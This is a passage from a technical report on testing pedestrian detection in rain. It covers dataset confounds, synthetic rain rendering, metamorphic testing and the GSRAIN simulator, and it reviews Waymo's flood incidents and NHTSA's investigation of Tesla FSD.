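The fog results suggest that Mahin and colleagues' design does not isolate the effect of the environment, although they say it does. Faster R-CNN's AP50 for trucks was 27% higher in fog than in clear weather, and the smallest detector's score for buses was 22% higher. Fog doesn't make trucks easier to see, so something else must differ between the collections. The published losses don't show these gains because the formula replaces any improvement with zero. The fog images contained only 23 buses, so chance may explain that result, but it is a less likely explanation for the 401 trucks. If a change of collection can raise a score by a quarter, it could also account for much of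 the 21% to 27% loss for people in rain.

Two more tests would help settle this. One would run the detectors on BDD100K's own rainy images, which already have bounding boxes. The other would run them on the dry pictures in ACDC (Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), which show the same places as its adverse-condition pictures. If the detectors also lost 20% on the dry pictures, rain would not be the cause.

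The study also ranks detectors by the share of their clear-weather score that they keep on average across the four conditions. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80%, while YOLO11m keeps 75%. But YOLO11m started higher and was still ahead in rain, with an AP50 for people of 0.49 against 0.39 for Faster R-CNN, so an engineer who chose the "most robust" detector by this ranking would have picked the one with the lower score in rain.

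Mahin and colleagues also checked whether confidence scores matched the share of boxes that were correct. For the three YOLO models, the average gap stayed below 0.03 in all weather conditions. For Faster R-CNN, it grew from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, so a confidence threshold chosen on clear-weather images would correspond to a different share of correct boxes in rain. Even a small gap is limited reassurance, because it doesn't account for pedestrians the detector missed.

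### An air jet in front of the lens

Researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz studied water on the lens, one cause of missed pedestrians. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* describes their system, a blower, tubes and nozzles that cost less than 100 euros and push a curtain of air across a camera on the outside of a car. They recorded 100 seconds in each condition and ran a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, on the images. As noted earlier, it found the pedestrian in 100% of images without rain, 8.3% in rain and 41.6% in rain with the air curtain on.

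The jet can't remove rain from the air between the car and the pedestrian, so if it rained equally hard in both wet recordings, the gain from 8.3% to 41.6% came from a clearer lens. But the researchers did not measure the rain, and a shower can easily weaken between recordings. They also used less than two minutes of video per condition, with one camera and one detector, which is far too little data to estimate how well such a jet would work on other cars.

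Even with the jet, the detector would be of little use for braking. If misses were independent, it would find the pedestrian in three consecutive images only 7% of the time. The camera had no windscreen or wiper in front of it, so the results apply more to exposed side and rear cameras than to one behind a windscreen.

### What else changes when it rains

The comparison between ACDC and BDD100K is an extreme case, but wet and dry images from a single collection also differ in ways largely unrelated to raindrops.

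Rain clouds darken the street, but the pictures may not look darker because the camera compensates. In the BDD100K images, objects were on average 5% brighter in rain. This compensation adds noise or motion blur, which a tester may then attribute to the rain. Restricting the test to daytime, as Brophy and colleagues did, removes the largest differences in light, but not the difference between a bright noon and a dark one.

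Mahin and colleagues' rain test images also contain fewer people and cars than their clear ones, with averages of 1.10 people and 4 cars per image, compared with 1.19 people and 11 cars. Fewer people can lower AP even when the detector finds the same share of them. For example, a detector might find 60% of the people in both a dry and a wet set of 1,000 images and draw 240 false boxes in each set. If the dry set contains 1,200 people, the detector finds 720, and 75% of its boxes are correct. If the wet set contains 600 people, it finds 360, and only 60% of its boxes are correct, which lowers AP.

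Annotators' errors can hide a real drop in detection. Suppose an annotator marks all 100 people on a dry street and the detector finds 70 of them, a recall of 70%. In rain, the annotator can make out only 80 of the same 100 people, and the detector finds 56 of those 80. Recall is still 70%, so the test shows no effect of rain, although the detector found 14 fewer people. If it had found someone the annotator missed, the tester would have counted that as a false alarm.

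Annotators can reduce this problem by checking neighbouring video frames, such as the one just after the wiper has passed, or by using lidar recordings. The RainSense team placed the dummy themselves, so they knew it was there even if nobody could spot it in a blurred image.

Testers should include people with umbrellas and hoods when measuring how many pedestrians a car misses on wet days, because people use them in the rain. To isolate the effect of water on the glass, they should compare people in the same clothes, since umbrellas and hoods would confound the comparison.

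### The same place, wet and dry

*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses recordings of the same routes in different conditions. The research group drove a car with five cameras along four routes (a campus, a motorway, a residential area and a country road) and recorded each in rain, fog, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. If a detector misses more people on the campus route when it is wet than when it is dry, neither the street layout nor the camera can be the reason.

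The light can still differ between recordings. Only the campus route has an additional recording in what the group calls sufficient light. On the other three routes, a tester has to compare rain with direct sunlight or dim conditions, so the light changes along with the weather. The pedestrians and traffic also differ from one drive to the next. For example, ten people may be waiting at a crossing on the dry day and only two on the wet day, perhaps farther away and behind a parked van.

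Staging the scene removes most of these differences. With a parked car and a dummy at a marked spot, the background, distance and clothing stay the same, and a disdrometer can record the rain. Brophy and colleagues point out that changing daylight still prevents a perfectly matched pair of images. A tester can limit this problem by recording just before, during and just after a shower, and noting the light level each time. Comparing the images from during and after the shower is particularly useful because the road is wet in both. If detection recovers as soon as the rain stops, and the wipers have cleared the glass by then, the wet road was probably not the main cause of the poorer detection.

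Recording from a parked car avoids one kind of confounding but leaves out some effects of driving in rain. By the earlier calculation, a parked car's windscreen catches less than half as much water as it would at 50 km/h, and there is no spray from a vehicle ahead. Staged pairs are therefore good for measuring the effect of falling rain on a known target, but drives along a fixed route are better for checking whether that effect matters in traffic.

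### Why violent storms are scarce

Storms are short, and a car has to be in the right place to record one. Suppose rain above 50 mm/h falls on a city for three hours a year. A car that records for eight hours a day will catch about one of those hours. If it passes 50 pedestrians in that hour, it will take six years to collect the 300 encounters needed to support a miss rate of 1%. Six cars could collect them in one year. In practice it would take longer, because fewer people are outside in heavy rain.

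Recorded storms can be hard to find later in a dataset that has only weather tags. BDD100K, for example, gives a downpour the same tag as a drizzle.

Safety and selection reduce the number further. The Japan Meteorological Agency considers driving dangerous above 50 mm/h, so a responsible team will often stop recording when the images become most useful. Images in which water covers everything are also hard to label, and a team that discards them removes the cases in which a detector is most likely to fail.

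Images of flooded roads are even scarcer. *FRED* (2026), a collection of recordings from such roads, notes a lack of data and research on them, despite several reports of automated vehicles failing to handle floodwater. General collections of bad-weather images mostly cover other conditions, such as snow, darkness and ordinary rain. A detector can therefore score well on every rain set in the table without being tested on a flooded road.

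## Synthetic rain in images and simulators

A computer can add a downpour to a photograph taken on a dry day, so testers don't have to wait for the few hours a year when it rains that hard. Any boxes that annotators have already drawn around pedestrians in the dry photograph remain correct in the wet version, because the pedestrians are in the same places. The tester can also show the same street at 5, 50 and 200 mm/h with the same people, clothes and parked cars, which avoids most of the differences that make natural wet and dry images hard to compare.

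Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, added rain of five intensities to 7,481 photographs from KITTI, a widely used collection of street images. This gave them about 37,000 rainy test images without any new labelling. They consider it prohibitive to collect a labelled set of images all taken in real rain of 100 mm/h. But synthetic images contain only the effects of rain that someone has programmed or a model has learned.

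### From drawn lines to streets a car can drive through

The simplest method is to draw bright lines over a photograph, as *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) did with Photoshop filters. This is quick, but the lines don't vary with distance, so a pedestrian 80 metres away looks no hazier than one at 10 metres.

Tremblay and colleagues calculated the rain from physics instead. Their program works as follows:

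1. Estimate the distance to everything in the photograph.
2. Fade each pixel according to its distance and the rainfall. At 50 mm/h, their formula gives an extinction coefficient of 4.3 per km, the same as the calculation for natural drops earlier.
3. Simulate the fall of every drop larger than 1 mm, together with the car's own motion, to find where each streak begins and ends in the image.
4. Take a streak of similar size from a library and stretch it to fit.
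5. Set the streak's brightness from the light the drop would gather from its surroundings.
6. Blend the streak into the photograph according to the exposure time, then restore the original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

For a stationary camera in 50 mm/h rain, only about 1.2% of the drops are large enough in the image to cover a pixel. The rest appear as haze.

This method leaves the road dry and the sky bright. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) adds some of what is missing. One model estimates distances and another marks the road and pavement. The program then mirrors the scene onto the ground, blurs the reflection, and adds puddles with random outlines and ripples before drawing the haze and streaks. The user chooses one of ten levels of rain, which are not rainfall rates in mm/h.

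Image-generating models learn what rain looks like from photographs of wet and dry streets, which need not show the same places. Tremblay and colleagues trained one such model, CycleGAN, on images from nuScenes. They asked 67 people to rate the realism of several kinds of picture and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Real rain scored 0.77, the CycleGAN images 0.68 and the physics-based images 0.44. Images made by combining the two methods scored 0.52.

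CycleGAN offers no control over how hard it rains, and it can change the scene. In one image it drew the reflection of a pole where there was no pole. It also blurred whole images, probably because its rainy training photographs had drops on the lens. In a comparison reported in *GSRAIN*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image added an umbrella over a pedestrian in the left camera's view but not in the other views. If a detector then misses the pedestrian, the tester cannot tell whether the rain or the umbrella caused the miss, so an image that looks more realistic to people can be a worse test image.

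All these methods edit stored images, so a late detection has no consequences. In a simulator, the car's software steers and brakes, and the next image depends on what it did. Developers can build the streets by hand in a graphics program such as CARLA, or reconstruct real streets from recordings, as *GSRAIN* does. The rain then has to look consistent over time and across cameras.

| Method | Rainfall set in mm/h | Wet road | Water on the glass | Car can react |
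|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streak filter, Tian and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
| Physics-based rendering, Tremblay and colleagues | up to 200 | no | no | no |
| Rendering with reflections, Tijink and colleagues | no, ten levels | yes | no | no |
| CycleGAN, Tremblay and colleagues | no | yes | general blur only | no |
| Reconstructed street, *GSRAIN* | up to 13 | yes | no | yes |

### Testing without new labels

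Metamorphic testing checks how a program's output changes when its input changes in a known way. For example, sin(−x) should equal −sin(x). A tester who doesn't know the correct sine of any number can still use this rule to find a fault in a program that calculates sines.

A pedestrian detector should still find a visible person when the tester adds rain to a photograph. The tester runs the detector on the dry photograph, adds rain and runs it again. If the first run puts a box around a person and no box in the second run overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5, the tester has found a possible fault. The dry result serves as the reference, so nobody has to label the photograph.

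This shortcut can give wrong results. If the detector misses the woman in both images, the test reports no fault. If the detector mistakes a signpost for a person in the dry image but corrects the mistake in the rainy one, the test reports a fault. Testers who already have labels should therefore use them.

Tian and colleagues applied the idea to driving in 2017. They tested three models from a competition run by Udacity, an online education company. The models took in camera images and produced a steering angle. A road doesn't bend because it is raining, so the angle should stay about the same. Since small differences are harmless, they allowed some error:

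(θ − θ_rain)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ is the recorded steering angle, θ_rain is the model's angle for the rainy image, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ, which sets how much larger the error may be in rain.

With λ at 5, they found 741 errors in rain, 650 of them from a single model, Chauffeur. They checked the errors by eye and judged 23 to be false alarms. The count means little without the value of λ, which sets the tolerance, because there were 6,133 errors with λ at 1 and only 63 with λ at 10.

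Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that *DeepTest*'s rain was just a group of lines, whereas real rain tends to wet the camera and blur the image. If a model fails on an unrealistic image, the image may be at fault. They trained an image-generating model on 1,000 frames from an hour-long YouTube video of hard rain, after removing by hand the frames that showed wipers crossing the windscreen. They then counted how often the steering angle changed by more than a set amount between the dry and rainy versions of an image:

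| Steering model | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 0 |

Autumn's results look odd because, if rain were making it steer less accurately, there should be more small errors than large ones, as with the other two models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it doesn't use information from earlier images as Chauffeur does. But the test itself may have caused the failures. Autumn calculates how the scene moves between images, and the generating model converts each image separately, so small inconsistencies between one rainy image and the next could look like violent motion. The study did not test this, but a tester should rule it out before attributing the failures to the steering model.

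Neither study tested pedestrian detection. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) extended the approach to object detectors, and *MarMot* (2023) applied it to monitoring driving systems while they run.

### When a miss is not a software fault

The rule fails if the rain hides the person. In the formula Tremblay and colleagues use, an object 50 metres away keeps 58% of its contrast even in rain falling at 200 mm/h, so haze alone should rarely hide a pedestrian at that distance. At 150 metres, it keeps only 20%. If a man's grey coat differs from the wall behind him by 10 brightness levels out of 255, the difference shrinks to 2 levels, which camera noise could easily conceal, and no detector could be expected to find him reliably in a single image.

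The tester can partly solve this problem by calculating how much contrast the added rain leaves, since what the program drew over each pixel is known. The tester then counts a miss as a software fault only if the remaining contrast is above a preset minimum. People can also check the doubtful images, although anyone who has just seen the dry version will know where to look.

A hidden pedestrian is still in danger, so the miss should count towards the car's detection distance in that rain, and the tester should check whether the car slowed down. A rule that demands unchanged behaviour suits detection and steering better than speed, because a car that drives as fast in a cloudburst as in sunshine would satisfy the rule but be driving badly.

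### GSRAIN: measured drops in a reconstructed street

*GSRAIN*, from Tongji University, combined measured rain with a street in which a simulated car can drive. The researchers rebuilt scenes from Waymo cars' recordings using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents them as millions of small, soft-edged ellipsoids. An image-generating model, fine-tuned on only 322 wet and dry photographs, then gave the scenes wet roads and dull light.

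The falling drops are based on the RainSense measurements. For each rainfall intensity, the researchers fitted the number of drops in a cubic metre of air and the spread of their diameters. They also fitted a curve for fall speed, which gives 3.4 metres a second for a drop 1 mm across. The program fills a 6-metre cube around the front of the car with drops that match these values. At 8.5 mm/h, the cube holds about 257,000 drops. As drops leave the cube, new ones enter from above.

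The published values make it possible to check the rain. Multiplying the number of drops by their average volume and speed gives the rainfall that the simulated drops would actually deliver:

| Intended rainfall (mm/h) | Drops per cubic metre | Average diameter (mm) | Rainfall calculated from the drops (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 271 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| 8.5 | 1,190 | 0.81 | 6.6 |
| 12.0 | 1,710 | 0.89 | 11.0 |

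The simulated rain is somewhat lighter than labeled, perhaps because the fitted curves leave out some of the largest drops, which carry a lot of water. The differences are no larger than those at some sprinkler sites.

Two other settings matter more for the camera. The first is exposure time, which the researchers set to 50 milliseconds, whereas Tremblay and colleagues used 2 milliseconds for KITTI and assumed 5 for nuScenes. A 1 mm drop leaves a streak 17 cm long in 50 milliseconds but less than 2 cm long in 5, and the longer streak is much fainter. The second is the opacity of the large blobs that make up the distant haze. It is fixed at 0.05 for each blob, so the strength of the haze does not follow directly from the measured drops.

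The researchers ran two small detectors, YOLOv10n and YOLO26n, on images of two junctions. For a light-coloured car near the camera, confidence was about 0.85 at every rainfall intensity. For a darker car farther away, confidence fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.4, and at 12.0 mm/h YOLO26n labelled the car a truck. The system would have missed the darker car with a confidence threshold of 0.5, but not with one of 0.25.

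For a real truck, YOLO26n's confidence fell from 0.63 to 0.41, and it misclassified the truck as a car at a rain rate of 8.5 mm/h. YOLOv10n made the same error even without rain, and its confidence in the wrong label rose as the rain got heavier. These examples fit the expectation that rain matters most for dark and distant objects, but they cover only a few vehicles and no pedestrians.

The researchers then let UniAD, a research system that plans a path directly from camera images, drive the simulated car. In the first scenario, another car cut in from 10 metres ahead while both were travelling at 18 km/h. In the second, the simulated car approached a stationary vehicle at 36 km/h from 40 metres away. The table shows the shortest time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by their closing speed.

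| Rainfall (mm/h) | Car cutting in | Stationary vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no collision, 0.11 s | no collision, 0.25 s |
| 1.2 | no collision, 0.15 s | no collision, 0.26 s |
| 8.5 | collision | no collision, 0.18 s |
| 12.0 | collision | no collision, 0.25 s |

Before the collisions, UniAD mostly drove faster than it had in clear weather and changed speed less sharply. This suggests that the rain affected how it responded to the other car. But it had almost crashed even in clear weather. If the gap was closing at 2 metres a second, 0.11 seconds corresponds to only 22 cm, so any small disturbance might have caused a collision.

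There is also only one result for each intensity. If two of the four cut-in runs had ended in a collision for reasons unrelated to rain, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two with the heaviest rain. The stationary-vehicle results show no steady trend. To establish that rain caused the collisions, the researchers would need to repeat each case with different random drops and slightly different starting positions.

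The method in *GSRAIN* only goes up to 13 mm/h, about a quarter of the 50 mm/h above which the Japan Meteorological Agency calls driving dangerous, so it can't show what happens in a violent storm. Adding more drops would not fix this, because the researchers have no measured drop sizes for such rain, and spray and water on the glass would matter more.

### Do the results carry over to natural rain?

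Xia and colleagues distinguish two ways to check a simulation. A direct check compares simulated conditions, such as drop sizes, with real ones. An indirect check compares how a system performs in simulated and real conditions. The indirect check matters more for a pedestrian test, because simulated rain can look right to people and still affect a detector differently than real rain does.

Tremblay and colleagues' results allow a rough, indirect comparison of synthetic and real rain. Synthetic rain of 200 mm/h lowered the average precision of six detectors on KITTI by 12% to 30%. On real photographs from nuScenes, one of the six, YOLOv2, lost about half its average precision in rain. The paper's text gives a fall from 32.5% to 16.3% and its table gives 24.7% to 11.1%, but the relative loss is similar.

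The real photographs show dark streets, heavy cloud and out-of-focus drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain. Ordinary wet weather therefore appeared to do more harm than an extreme simulated cloudburst without the darkness, cloud or lens drops. The comparison is inexact because the two tests used different streets and the rainy nuScenes photographs came from only 15 scenes. Still, the result fits the optical calculations, in which falling drops did much less harm than water on the glass.

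Tijink and colleagues tested how the rendering method affects the result. They added rain to photographs from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and ran models that assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. They then compared the scores with those on ACDC's photographs of real rain. Scores stayed close to clear-weather levels with two of the older methods but fell well below real-rain levels with the physics-based renderer. The new method produced scores close to those in real rain for one model but lowered them too much for the other two, especially at high settings.

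A tester could therefore conclude that rain is almost harmless, or that it is worse than it really is, depending on which program drew it. Agreement with ACDC does not prove that the synthetic rain is realistic either, because the dry and rainy photographs come from different collections, as in the study by Mahin and colleagues.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared real and simulated disturbances more systematically. Their set has no rain, but fog and snow are useful parallels. They recorded about 10,000 labelled frames around Beijing, including clean ones to which they added simulated weather. They trained a camera-based detector called SMOKE on clean images and tested how well it located cars in three dimensions. The scores below are average precision in per cent, with one simulated score for each of three programs:

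| Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8, 23.1, 31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4, 16.4, 22.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7, 29.9, 30.6 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5, 16.5, 31.5 |

SMOKE scored exactly 38.8 in every condition with a fourth program, Robo3D. It got the same score when a disturbance affected only the lidar, so 38.8 is probably its score on unaltered images. If so, real fog lowered the score by 80%, while simulated fog lowered it by between 21% and 41%.

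Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the real one. All three programs in the table meet this standard in light snow, but none does in moderate snow or fog, the conditions that did the most harm. This is a reason for caution when simulating storms, although the real fog and snow scenes also differed from the clean ones in their streets and traffic.

RainSense could provide a fairer test of synthetic rain. A researcher could add synthetic rain to its clear-weather recordings, at the intensities measured in its rainy ones, and check whether a detector loses the dummy at the same distance in synthetic rain as in real rain. *GSRAIN* uses drop sizes from RainSense but does not include this comparison.

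### What the images leave out

The largest omission in synthetic rain is usually moving water on the glass. Tijink and colleagues say their method does not model drops on the lens and that other methods rarely do. They suggest this is why their images resemble another set of real rain images more closely than ACDC's photographs, which often show such drops. A model trained on photographs taken through wet lenses may learn to blur the image, but a general blur does not reproduce the effect of a drop sliding across a pedestrian for a second and a half.

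Wipers are also missing. Zhang and colleagues removed the frames with wipers, which made their training images cleaner but left out part of what a camera behind a windscreen records. None of these methods simulates the spray behind a lorry, although Tijink and colleagues add a thin layer of mist near the ground.

Camera exposure is hard to imitate. Tremblay and colleagues restore the average brightness of a photograph, but this does not add the noise or motion blur of a real picture taken under a storm cloud. Sharp shadows from the sun may also remain from the dry photograph.

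The people don't change either, so the images are a poor sample of pedestrians on a wet evening.

### Which uses survive

Synthetic rain works well for finding possible faults. If a detector stops detecting a clearly visible child when faint streaks are added, engineers have a specific image to investigate, even if the streaks are imperfect. They should then try to reproduce the failure under sprinklers or in natural rain.

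Synthetic rain also helps engineers compare two versions of the same software. After every update, they can run both on identical images and see whether the new version misses people the old one found. They could also run all 864 cases from the earlier example in a simulator and choose the ones most worth testing on a track. Because testers can switch on each effect separately, they can get an indication of which effects deserve attention. In the tests by Tijink and colleagues, adding reflections on the road lowered the scores of pixel-labelling models more than adding puddles did.

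Developers also train detectors on synthetic rain, with mixed results. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, reported that this improved detection in real rain from nuScenes by 15%. Tijink and colleagues found no clear benefit for a newer detector on ACDC, although their images helped other models recognise wet roads and pavements. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) notes more generally that models trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones, because the objects, backgrounds and sensors differ. Developers therefore need to measure any improvement on natural rain. Tian and colleagues cut one steering model's error in rain from 0.13 to 0.07 by retraining it, but they measured this on more of the same synthetic rain.

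The evidence does not support using synthetic rain alone to estimate how many pedestrians a car will miss in a storm, or to set the rainfall limit in its operational design domain. Both uses require an accurate estimate of how much rain reduces detection, and different programs give very different estimates for the same scenes. A good result is particularly weak evidence when the images leave out water on the glass, because a car that detects every pedestrian through simulated streaks at 200 mm/h may still miss one behind a single real drop.

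## What deployed vehicles have shown in rain and storms

Automated cars in service encounter spray, floods and dark skies, which tests with sprinklers and synthetic images mostly leave out. After a serious enough failure, the operator has to explain it to a regulator, and the explanation can be more informative than the accident itself. The most detailed recent example involves a flooded road rather than a pedestrian.

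### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek, as Ferrell reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, described the event in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the road had a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, and the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

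Four days later, Waymo decided to recall all 3,791 cars that ran the affected software and could operate without a driver. In its reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA said that on faster roads the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water.

The car detected the flood but responded wrongly. A test that only checked its detections against a labelled picture of that road could have passed it. Even a track test might have passed it if the tester had counted slowing down as a success.

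The field for the cause is blank in the recall report, so outsiders can only guess why the car kept going. The software may have underestimated the water's depth, which is an easy mistake to make from a camera image. It may have detected the water with too little confidence to trigger a full response. Or it may have been weighted against stopping in a fast lane, where the car could be hit from behind. The first problem would call for better depth estimates, the second for a lower confidence threshold and the third for a new driving rule. The San Francisco news site SFist suspects that Waymo over-corrected an older fault that made its cars stop in traffic for small puddles. That is speculation, but it would fit a defect confined to faster roads.

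The car may also have detected the flood too late. At 40 mph (64 km/h) on a wet road, with the braking and half-second delay assumed earlier, a car needs 41 metres to stop. If it recognised the flood from only 20 metres, it would still enter the water at about 52 km/h under full braking. Waymo hasn't published the detection distance. But it says a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane, which suggests a bad decision more than a lack of room. To distinguish these cases, a tester would have to log the distance at detection, the depth the software estimated and the action it selected.

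Waymo restricted its service on the day of the accident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Because it owns every affected car, it could apply the limits to all of them at once. Ferrell quotes the company as saying it was also refining its operations during intense rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur.

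These limits narrow the operational design domain. They depend on Waymo predicting where the water will be, because they don't correct the decision that put the car in the creek. A car that meets an unexpected flood could make the same mistake. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), another Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after the company had issued its update.

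In May, Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing it. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) mentions the added weather limits and the software safeguards Waymo had said it was working on, but no finished repair.

### Stalled cars in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of heavy rain and local flooding, CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The company had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before stopping service shortly after 11 a.m., according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Even so, the city's mayor counted at least five Waymos stuck in flooded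 streets.

A Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other drivers (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A passenger in another Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car had stopped at a flooded junction. According to Infobae, which relays her account, Waymo's staff tried and failed for half an hour before moving the car remotely into the right-hand lane.

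On Oak Street, the car made roughly the opposite error to the one in San Antonio. Waymo can't remove both errors just by making its cars more or less cautious. Suppose a car estimates a 10% chance that the water ahead is too deep, and its developer considers driving into deep water 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly. As with confidence thresholds, the car should stop whenever the chance is above 1/21, or about 5%. At 10% it therefore stops, and nine times out of ten it blocks the street needlessly. A better estimate of depth would reduce both kinds of error. The ability to turn round would also help, because a needless stop would then do much less harm.

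Some of these cars may have been right to stop, but the reports don't give the depth of the water. Infobae describes one car as disabled within a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard, which could mean it had driven in too far. The reports show that a flood test should continue after the car stops, so that the tester can also record whether the car leaves a passable lane open, whether it can find another way out, and how long it needs human help.

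Help from human monitors can run short when many cars need it at once. According to SFist, Waymo said its cars stalled during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 because they all sent requests for confirmation at the same time and overwhelmed the monitors. A storm that floods a dozen junctions could cause the same backlog, which a track test with a single car would not reveal.

The November storm is also hard to compare with any test, because nobody has published the rainfall at the places where the cars stopped. Infobae reported 58.7 mm of rain in downtown San Francisco that Wednesday, close to the city's average for all of November. That averages 2.4 mm/h over 24 hours, which the American Meteorological Society would call light, but the morning's downpours must have been far more intense.

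### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that requires a human to watch the road. It relies on cameras alone, while Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, so Tesla's record is better evidence of what happens when a camera can't see.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered areas of poor visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of these conditions, but does not mention rain.

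In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle "cannot clear", and a footnote gives "general rain" as a condition that windscreen wipers may clear. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but not in rain.

The footnote is reasonable for moderate rain on a camera behind a good wiper, but less convincing for side and rear cameras without wipers, or for the spray behind a lorry. Dense spray might well count as one of the "airborne obscurants" in NHTSA's definition, so the investigation could still cover some wet-weather crashes, but it is not a finding that FSD fails in rain.

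By March 2026 the count had risen from four crashes to nine. NHTSA then moved from the preliminary stage to a more detailed one, an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The summary adds that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and that in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

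The missing warnings are the findings most relevant to rain. Any camera will sometimes lose its view, and the driver can take over only if the car detects the problem and warns them in time. If the software fails to detect fog, testers have good reason to check whether it detects water on the glass. The fog results may not carry over to rain, though, because drops on a lens look quite different from fog and a system might recognise one but not the other.

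Tesla began work on an improved version of its visibility check in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In its opening document for the engineering analysis (2026), NHTSA also raises concerns about the updated version and plans to examine six more recent incidents.

In July, NHTSA also asked Tesla about changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they had led to more missed detections. It asked why a 2024 update had turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers are more likely to overlook a quieter alert, though false alarms annoy them less.

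Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Around mid-September, the investigation was still at the engineering-analysis stage. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* describes this stage as the last step before NHTSA decides on a recall. Opening an engineering analysis doesn't establish that a defect exists.

The nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate either, because the 3.2 million vehicles are those equipped with FSD, and many owners may seldom use it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly distances in each driving mode, but not for distances by weather. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

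### Safety claims and the weather

Operators' safety claims usually cover all their driving combined. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo's cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the company's data from 170 million driverless miles. The article doesn't break this figure down by weather. Tesla has posted that using FSD makes driving "even safer". When someone said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Neither post gives figures for rain. NHTSA quotes both in its letter and asks Tesla whether they match what the system can do.

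Like a score from mostly dry test images, an overall crash figure can hide a poor record in rain. Suppose human drivers would have had 130 pedestrian crashes over the distance a fleet has driven, and the fleet had 10. Suppose also that 3% of the distance was in rain and that humans crash equally often per mile in wet and dry weather. These numbers are invented, but they give the same 13-fold advantage:

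| Weather | Crashes expected from human drivers | Crashes by the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 126 | 6 |
| Rain | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 130 | 10 |

This fleet would be 21 times safer than humans in dry weather and no safer in rain. Even with a full breakdown, the rain result would be very uncertain. With four crashes, the 95% interval for the true average is about 1 to 10, so the fleet's crash rate in rain could be anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to two and a half times as high.

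### Comparing crash records fairly

To compare automated and human driving in rain, a researcher needs the number of crashes and the distance driven in rain for both groups. The roads, times of day, rainfall and rules for what counts as a crash should also match. A robotaxi company may log a scraped bumper that a private driver would never report, which makes the robotaxi look less safe.

Crash reports often record the weather, but the distance driven in rain is seldom published. Without it, comparing automated cars with human drivers by the share of their crashes that happened in rain can be badly misleading. About a tenth of American crashes happen in rain. Suppose an automated fleet has 200 crashes, 10 of them (5%) in rain, and does 2% of its driving in rain, while humans do 8% of theirs in rain. Rain then multiplies the fleet's crash rate by 2.6 and the human rate by only 1.3, even though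 the fleet has the smaller share of crashes in rain. With just 10 crashes in rain, the 5% is also uncertain, and the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

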